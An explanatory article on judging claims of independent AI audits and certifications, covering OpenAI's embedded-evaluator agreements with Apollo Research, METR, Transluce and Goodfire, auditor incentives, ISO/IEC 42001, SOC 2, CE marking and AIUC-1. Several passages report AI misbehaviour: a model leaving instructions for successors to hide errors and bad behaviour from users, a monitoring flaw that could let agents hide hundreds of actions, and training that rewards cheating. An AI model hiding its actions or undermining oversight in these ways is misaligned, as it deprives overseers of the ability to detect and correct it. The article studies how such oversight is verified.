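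Both companies' main argument is that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and it disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

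Information that a company wants to keep secret may also be evidence that readers need. For example, a precise description of how a company monitors its agents could help a competitor, but a reader may need it to judge whether the monitoring works. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology business, but their effect on an evaluation depends heavily on who decides what is confidential.

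The security measures also have drawbacks. An evaluator that can work for only one developer at a time will depend more on that developer, and employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching.

In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter does not bind any developer, so a claim that an evaluation was independent "in line with researchers' recommendations" would still need the contract terms to back it up.

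An earlier open letter, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to give legal and technical protection to people who study their models in good faith. Stanford CRFM similarly proposed in 2025 that developers promise not to sue researchers who appear to have followed the rules. Researchers who work without an invitation are about as independent as anyone can be, because they have no contract with the developer and don't submit reports for its approval. But they usually see only what the public sees. A developer can offer outsiders more information in exchange for more control, and evaluators have to decide whether to accept.

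### Would competing auditors go easy on developers?

So far, a few non-profits and one consulting firm have done most of the work described here. Some policy proposals would create a market of verifiers. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, begin with the risk of letting developers judge themselves. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of that summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

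Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an alternative in which the government would specify the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed private organisations would compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Developers that opted in would get a trusted signal for customers and more legal certainty.

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers would reward leniency. A verifier that asks for more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive, so developers would go to a competitor. The verifiers that survive would be those that do the minimum quickly and cheaply.

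Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could try another. The agencies also had government certification. Being strict would have lost them business immediately, whereas the penalties for being lenient came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl also mentions the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

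Scholl doubts that AI customers will always prevent this by insisting on strict verifiers, the way people who buy buildings want strict fire codes. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who neither made nor bought it, and some customers may see light verification as a sign that a developer is concentrating on features.

Advocates of licensed verifiers can answer that a verifier would risk its whole business by pleasing one client with a false pass, because the government could revoke its licence for failing to secure the required outcomes. This threat works only if somebody notices the false pass. If the failure is a rare disaster, a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anyone found out.

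AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. This would give insurers a strong reason to assess the risk accurately, but only if they were willing to cover harm from AI.

Another option is to assign verifiers at random, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient one. But Scholl objects that verifiers would then have no reason to compete, and Fathom expects competition to improve the science of testing.

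### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evidence on this dispute from AI itself is scarce. The closest experiment comes from Gujarat, India, where plants with high pollution potential have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

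The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
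- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (roughly $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

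The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to check the old reports. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The gap was especially large for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

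The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks, and the new system narrowed that gap by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

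Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them. A reader should therefore consider the terms of the particular job as well as the evaluator's reputation.

The trial gives Scholl considerable support. Gujarat's auditors already held a government certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting, in part because the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Licensing verifiers would achieve little if the licensing body behaved the same way.

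But the new system used private auditors too, and their reports became much more accurate. The system also partly addresses Scholl's objection to random assignment. The auditors couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. The researchers found some evidence, from a non-randomized comparison, that this bonus improved reporting further. But a bonus for matching a second measurement wouldn't necessarily encourage anyone to invent a better test, which is the kind of competition Fathom hopes for.

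Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The trial therefore doesn't prove that central payment alone makes auditors honest.

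Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could repeat a reading and expose a false one. An AI evaluator can be lenient without reporting anything false, by choosing easy tests, putting little effort into them or wording a finding gently. A second team that repeated the easy tests would get the same reassuring result.

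Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would also be difficult. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well. A plant in Gujarat that refused to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, while a developer that volunteers for an evaluation can usually turn down an evaluator it doesn't want.

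The trial is most relevant to evaluators that developers hire for a fee, like the one in the invented claim. Its 29% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for them, though, because Gujarat's market was unusually corrupt and cheap. The trial is less relevant to METR, which charges nothing and publishes under its own name. No one has run a comparable experiment on evaluators whose main reward is access.

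## Comparing the announced scope with the access given

Even an evaluator with full control of its report can only draw conclusions about what it could examine. Developers often announce an evaluation before it starts, and the evaluators may see less than readers of the announcement expect. OpenAI's embedded assessments of late 2026 are a useful case because OpenAI and the evaluators published many of the terms, then disagreed publicly about how one agreement was working.

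### From the pledge to the dispute

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside his company. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes his pledge to give them "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in to show that someone was overseeing its work.

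On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model's network). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needed. It also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

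Within three weeks, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. The talks were continuing on 5 December. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but her remark didn't settle what Apollo would get to see.

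### What the four agreements cover

The terms below come from OpenAI's announcement, the assessors' own statements and press reports.

| Assessor | Question | Models | Length | Contact with OpenAI staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints from training | Four months, with a team of six | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
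| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed? | Checkpoints from that run | No length given | No details given | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Six weeks from early December | Researchers who can provide context | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
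| Goodfire | Can interpretability help OpenAI monitor and debug training? | Models in training | No length given | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that score well. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating scores well.

The four organisations are doing different jobs. Goodfire's is the furthest from an audit, since OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the findings. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, and in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is closer to supplementation than to confirmation. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A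 second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI declined, and explain how this affected the conclusions. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted version. Before its staff arrived, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

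Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", and an Italian report, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, gives the details. Apollo can see relevant code and training data, read reinforcement learning records, including the rewards the model earned, and query intermediate checkpoints. This access covers only agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering.

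Conversations with staff have separate rules. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't authorised brings Apollo confidential information relevant to its research, Apollo has to end the conversation and go through OpenAI. Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. This protects readers, though they still wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

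### Which of Apollo's claims could it assess?

Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. There is some evidence that models do this kind of thing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and bad behaviour from users.

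OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The first three claims are that something doesn't happen, and the fourth is that OpenAI could notice it if it did. Apollo could disprove any of them with one good counterexample, which it might find even with narrow access. To support them, it would have to look nearly everywhere a counterexample could be. So if Meinke's description is right, the narrow scope mainly limits how much reassurance Apollo can offer.

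It isn't entirely clear what "one part of one model's training" refers to. According to Elbadil's Arabic-language article *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the "part" was the entire training run of a frontier model called "GPT-next". Both descriptions could be true, because developers train a model in several stages and may call each one a run. A complete reinforcement learning run, for example, would still be one part of the model's training. But roon may have meant all the stages, in which case Apollo has access to considerably more of the training than Meinke's phrase suggests.

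Apollo could test the first claim most thoroughly. It could examine the tasks and rewards in its part of the training and check whether the model ever scored better by evading oversight. Finding no such cases would not rule them out in the other stages, or in models that OpenAI trained differently.

To check the second claim, Apollo needs models to test. If it can query checkpoints from the run, it can try hard to provoke subversion in them. But later training might remove a bad tendency or introduce one, so Apollo would need to repeat the tests on the finished model before drawing a conclusion about it.

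Training records can't support the third claim. Apollo would also need to know what the models did when OpenAI's staff used them for work, and what the monitoring systems flagged. By Apollo's own reasoning, this gap is serious. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026), published seven weeks before the agreement, argued that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release.

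The fourth claim is partly testable. Apollo could look for subversive behaviour in the run and then check whether the model's written reasoning revealed it. If it found no such behaviour, it would have to provoke some to test whether it could be detected. It would also need to test the monitors that OpenAI uses day to day, because an automated system may well miss reasoning that a researcher spots after hours of reading.

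Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access offered "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". If Meinke is right about the scope, this is clearly true of the third claim. For the other three, Apollo could produce useful findings about the part it saw, but not a conclusion as broad as the claim.

### OpenAI's case and its critics'

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries NPR's story, reports that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening up some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has a legitimate interest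 in keeping these from competitors, and starting with a small pilot is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong.

Limited access can also produce useful results. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in their summer pilot, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An outsider with only public access would have had little chance of finding it. In the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce won more freedom to tell readers about redactions than METR and Redwood had that summer.

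Critics mostly accept that the work is worth doing but object that it is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator working from a list of documents may not know what else to ask for.

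Mother Jones objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but other sources confirm each point for Apollo or Transluce. The article also cites a standard that METR set out in October, under which evaluators studying unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

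Time also limits what evaluators can see. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers from METR and Redwood had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six weeks or four months is a clear improvement, but a developer can still hand over more material than evaluators have time to read.

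The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly for sharing confidential information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators after the Hugging Face incident. He described Altman's pledge as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. These researchers may hold a grudge, and their comments don't prove what OpenAI intends. But they saw some of the negotiations, and the published terms are consistent with their account.

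OpenAI has good reasons for starting small, but they don't answer the complaint about the pledge. Altman chose a standard for embedded evaluation when he said "employee-like", even if the field doesn't have one.

### The pledge, the announcement and the eventual reports

Altman's pledge, OpenAI's November announcement and whatever OpenAI writes about the results are separate statements, and one could be accurate while another is false.

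OpenAI had not kept the pledge by early December. "Employee-like" leaves some room for interpretation, since few employees can see everything, but employees can normally read the company's internal messages and talk to colleagues without an approved list. Transluce has said that its own access falls short. The former employees believe OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, but that is less clear. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access, so it could still keep the pledge.

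The November announcement described the access more accurately. OpenAI did not repeat "employee-like", wrote of "selected" models and "some" of its researchers' resources, and disclosed that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. But "deep access" is too vague to check. A hurried reader might also assume that all four assessors would get every resource OpenAI listed, although OpenAI said that access would depend on each evaluation's needs.

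Chen disputes Meinke's account, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's announcement was accurate about Apollo. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI said it would provide selected public and unreleased models, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If it then limited Apollo to one part of one model's training, it gave less than it had announced. Chen's reference to "initial access" wouldn't excuse the difference, because the list already described the initial stage. OpenAI may still agree to a wider scope. If it doesn't, it should correct the announcement, even if it intended to provide everything on the list when it published it.

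When the reports appear, OpenAI will have to match its wording to what each assessor saw. Suppose Apollo examines one reinforcement learning run and finds no problem. OpenAI could truthfully write that "Apollo Research examined one training run of this model and found no sign that the run rewarded subversion", and link to Apollo's list of the questions it couldn't assess. Saying that Apollo had found OpenAI's models free of subversion would claim more than Apollo had examined.

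A favourable report from Transluce would need similarly careful reading. OpenAI selects the alignment tests that Transluce reviews, so praise for those tests wouldn't extend to the rest. The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results on internal-only models, so OpenAI would mislead readers if it presented the absence of alarming results about those models as a good result.

OpenAI should also avoid combining the four assessments into a single claim. "Four independent assessors examined our safety" would be roughly true, but many readers would think four teams had checked the same thing and agreed. Faisal's headline already calls Apollo's work a "safety audit".

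### Striking out what the access can't support

A reader can make this comparison for any announcement by first listing everything a reasonable customer would conclude from it, including things the developer never quite stated. The reader can then work out which models, records and people an evaluator would need to see before agreeing with each conclusion, compare this with the published terms, and cross out whatever the evaluator couldn't have established. It helps to write the list before reading the terms, since it is easy to forget a first impression after learning the details.

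| Conclusion a reader might draw from OpenAI's announcement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will study material that the public can't see | Keep | The agreements include unreleased models, training records and internal tests |
| The outsiders will see what an employee sees | Strike out | OpenAI limits the models, records and staff, and nobody can read Slack |
| Four teams will check the same safety claims | Strike out | Each team has a different task |
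| Apollo will establish whether models have attempted subversion in internal use | Undecided | This needs records of internal use, and the scope is in dispute |
| Somebody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments | Strike out | As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers this |
| The public will hear about any serious problem the assessors find | Strike out | OpenAI can redact evidence, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

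The results are provisional. If OpenAI gives Apollo the records of internal use, it becomes reasonable to hope for the fourth conclusion. If the terms are secret, readers can't keep any conclusion that depends on them, and they have good reason to ask the developer for the details.

The same exercise shows that the developer should replace "audited" with "tested" in the invented claim. A customer who reads "audited" will probably conclude that the evaluator looked at how the developer trained the model, how it handles incidents and whether its records match its statements. With ten working days and API access, the evaluator could see only how the model answered prompts.

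## Reading certificates and seals

The other half of the invented claim, "certified safe", depends on a certificate. Certificates are easier to check than most statements about AI because they are short, follow a fairly standard layout and come from a body that can confirm whether they are genuine. But customers often see only a logo or the word "certified" on a web page, and they can't tell from either what the certifier examined.

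### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to deal with those risks, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does this.

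If a company's procedure requires a risk assessment before each launch, the auditor may ask for the assessments from recent launches and check that the right people signed them and acted on them. The auditor doesn't need to prompt the model. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or list abilities that a model mustn't have. Each company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could hold the same certificate even though one accepts risks that the other would refuse.

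The certificate is still some evidence of safety, because a company that looks for risks in an orderly way will probably find more of them. But the evidence is weak, because a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still misjudge a danger.

### The lines of a certificate

A management-system certificate usually fits on a page or two.

| Line | What to look for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
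| Standard | The number and year, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The certificate may be for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security |
| Certified organisation | A full legal name and address | It may belong to a parent company or subsidiary, not the seller |
| Scope statement | The activities, products and sites covered | The product on sale may fall outside it |
| Issuer | The certifier's full legal name | Separate companies can trade under similar names |
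| Accreditation | The accreditation body's name or mark | The certifier may have no accreditation, or only for other standards |
| Dates | First issue, latest issue and expiry | Old certificates can stay on websites |
| Follow-up checks | The date and result of the last one, which a reader may have to ask for | The certifier may have suspended the certificate since |

The scope statement deserves the most attention. When AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it named Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe as covered. A customer using another AWS service would have had to ask whether the certificate covered it. Bedrock offers models from several developers, and a certificate for how AWS manages the service doesn't show that each model was assessed.

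ISO defines accreditation as formal recognition by an independent body that a certifier operates according to international standards. Accreditation isn't compulsory, and ISO says a certifier without it may still be reputable, but customers then have to judge the certifier's competence for themselves.

An accreditation has its own scope. When UKAS (2024), Britain's national accreditation body, accredited the certifier NQA, it listed the work NQA was competent to do in a separate schedule. A certifier could therefore be accredited for factory quality systems but not for AI. BSI (2026), a British certifier, made the scope of its accreditation clear when it announced that American, British and Dutch bodies had all accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

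Management-system certificates normally run for three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for a "surveillance" audit, which is shorter than the original. AWS reported passing its first surveillance audit in November 2025, a year after it announced the certificate. It said the audit had "no findings", meaning the auditor recorded no failures to meet the standard. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate between these visits, but the copy on the company's website would look the same, so it is worth checking the certificate's current status.

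ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs readers to IAF CertSearch, an online database run by the International Accreditation Forum. A new body, Global ACI, has since taken over the forum's role. The database lists only accredited certificates, so a certificate missing from it may still be genuine but unaccredited. The certifier can confirm whether it is genuine.

### Anthropic's announcement

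In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had "achieved accredited certification" under ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for "our AI management system". This opening sentence is accurate and includes the standard, the edition and the thing certified. Anthropic also names the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredited Schellman, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. It says the certificate is on its Trust Center, a site for security and compliance documents.

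Other parts of the announcement claim more. The headline describes the certification as "for responsible AI", which is broader than a management system. Anthropic then writes that the certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety" and hopes it will give the public further assurance of that commitment. Anthropic doesn't say that its models are certified safe, and a company can be strongly committed to safety and manage it well without having a safe model. But a hurried reader who sees "certification", "safety" and "independent validation" within a few lines may well think the models have been certified safe.

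Anthropic's list of "key elements" includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Anthropic does this testing, and the certifier, Schellman, checks that Anthropic has a process for it. A customer could easily conclude from the list that Schellman had tested Claude.

The announcement also leaves out the certificate's expiry date and its scope statement, which says which of Anthropic's activities and products the certified system covers. It links to the certificate, which is a reasonable way to supply those details. A customer reading the post in late 2026 should also ask about surveillance audits, because nearly two years will have passed by then. A plainer headline, such as "Anthropic's AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001", would have avoided most of the ambiguity.

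### Rules on how companies use the marks

ISO writes standards and doesn't certify anyone, so a developer that writes "certified by ISO" is making a false statement, even if it has a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the standard for certifiers of management systems. European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* quotes its rule that a mark and the text beside it must leave no ambiguity about what was certified and who certified it. The question was whether a client could shorten a certifier's name when several companies around the world share the short version. A customer would have trouble checking the certificate without the full name.

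The same standard bars companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that people might take to mean the product conforms to a standard. Certifiers pass this rule on to their clients. Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023) allows a client to mention its certified management system in information accompanying a product, but not to imply that the product itself is certified. The statement must identify the organisation, the type of management system and its standard, and the certifier.

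AI models have no physical packaging, so the closest equivalent is probably the product's web page or login screen. An ISO/IEC 42001 badge next to a button marked "Try our assistant" would look very much like a mark on a product. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, warns clients that a website which rearranges itself for small screens must not separate the logo from the statement explaining it. ETS Certification requires clients to review how they use its mark whenever the scope of their certification changes.

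Certifiers mostly enforce these rules through contracts with their clients, and they may be reluctant to discipline a company that pays them. Customers can prompt a certifier to act, and ISO advises people who see a misleading claim to complain first to the certifier that issued the certificate.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is a report by a firm of certified public accountants on how a company protects the data and systems its customers depend on. It isn't a certificate, although many AI companies advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". The accountants use criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

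A certificate means that a certifier has decided the organisation meets a standard. A SOC 2 report instead contains an opinion from accountants, who may find that the controls (safeguards such as access restrictions) were adequate with some exceptions, or inadequate. A company with a poor report could still truthfully write "we have completed a SOC 2 examination". Customers therefore need the report itself, which companies commonly share under a confidentiality agreement.

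SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose a company has a rule that employees lose access to customer data on the day they leave. For a Type I report, the accountants would check that the company had a suitable procedure. For a Type II report, they would also pick some employees who left during the period and look up when each one lost access. A Type II report is therefore usually much stronger evidence, though it too goes out of date.

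Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests asking which systems the audit report leaves out, when the testing took place, what has changed since and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. Even a clean report mainly covers data and security.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

The letters CE on a toy or a phone charger mean that the manufacturer declares the product meets the EU's requirements. The EU AI Act extends the mark to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Act doesn't provide for CE marks on general-purpose models, so a developer can't use one to vouch for a large language model itself.

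For most kinds of high-risk AI that the Act itself lists, including those used in hiring, education and credit, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does the assessment, and no outsider has to examine the system. The provider compares its quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the mark. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a declaration by the maker, so a sales page that called such a system "EU-certified" would mislead customers.

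The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises. Otherwise they must use a "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a national government. AI in a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, follows that law's procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

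A customer can often tell the difference by looking at the mark. If the procedure requires a notified body, that body's identification number appears with the letters, and the customer can look it up. The letters alone usually mean that the provider assessed itself. A self-assessment has some value, because the provider takes legal responsibility for the declaration and the authorities can ask for the evidence, but it doesn't support a claim of independent examination.

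### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs itself, and SOC 2 mostly covers data and security, so neither gives customers much information about how an AI agent will behave. AIUC-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, writes the standard with advice from outside experts.

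Approved auditors check a company's safeguards, and the agent goes through technical tests designed to make it fail, for example by leaking data or following malicious instructions. Schellman, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, was the first firm to audit for AIUC-1. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

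This is much closer to product certification than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because somebody tests the agent. Quarterly testing suits software that changes often, although an agent could still change considerably between tests. The customer needs to check which version of the standard applied and which agent the certificate covers, since a company may sell several.

AIUC's independence is harder to judge. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and stands to gain if certified companies buy insurance. In ISO's system, separate organisations write the standards and approve the auditors. Insurance may help keep AIUC honest, because insurers lose money if a badly tested agent causes a claim. But AIUC also needs companies to adopt its new standard, which gives it a reason not to make certification too difficult. A few years of claims and published failures would show customers which incentive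 is stronger.

### When certifiers don't check

Privacy seals for websites have a longer record, and it isn't encouraging. TRUSTe sold these seals and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors couldn't tell which sites had missed a recheck, because those sites displayed the same seal as the ones that had passed.

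In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first published in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether websites with seals deserved more trust by comparing TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings for roughly half a million websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to see whether spam followed, and downloaded programs to check for spyware and similar unwanted software. By those ratings, about 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

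Edelman's explanation was that a dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known, reputable one does. If the certifier hardly checks, dubious sites will apply in greater numbers and most will get through. Certified sites also tended to be larger commercial ones with more ways to misbehave, but the gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about membership, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

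The study has limits. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and harmful downloads, which only partly overlap with privacy. Edelman also advised SiteAdvisor. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine, so a TRUSTe seal did not prove bad conduct. His result is best read as a reason to find out how a certifier checks before relying on its seal. AI developers may face a similar temptation, since those with the most doubtful products have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get.

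A recent dispute over SOC 2 reports raises the same concern. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that uses AI to help companies gather evidence for such reports. In *Delve*, a blog post published on 18 March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused the company of faking compliance. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., the post alleged that Delve fabricated evidence of meetings and tests and relied on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The post compared leaked reports that allegedly used identical language about how effective a security procedure was.

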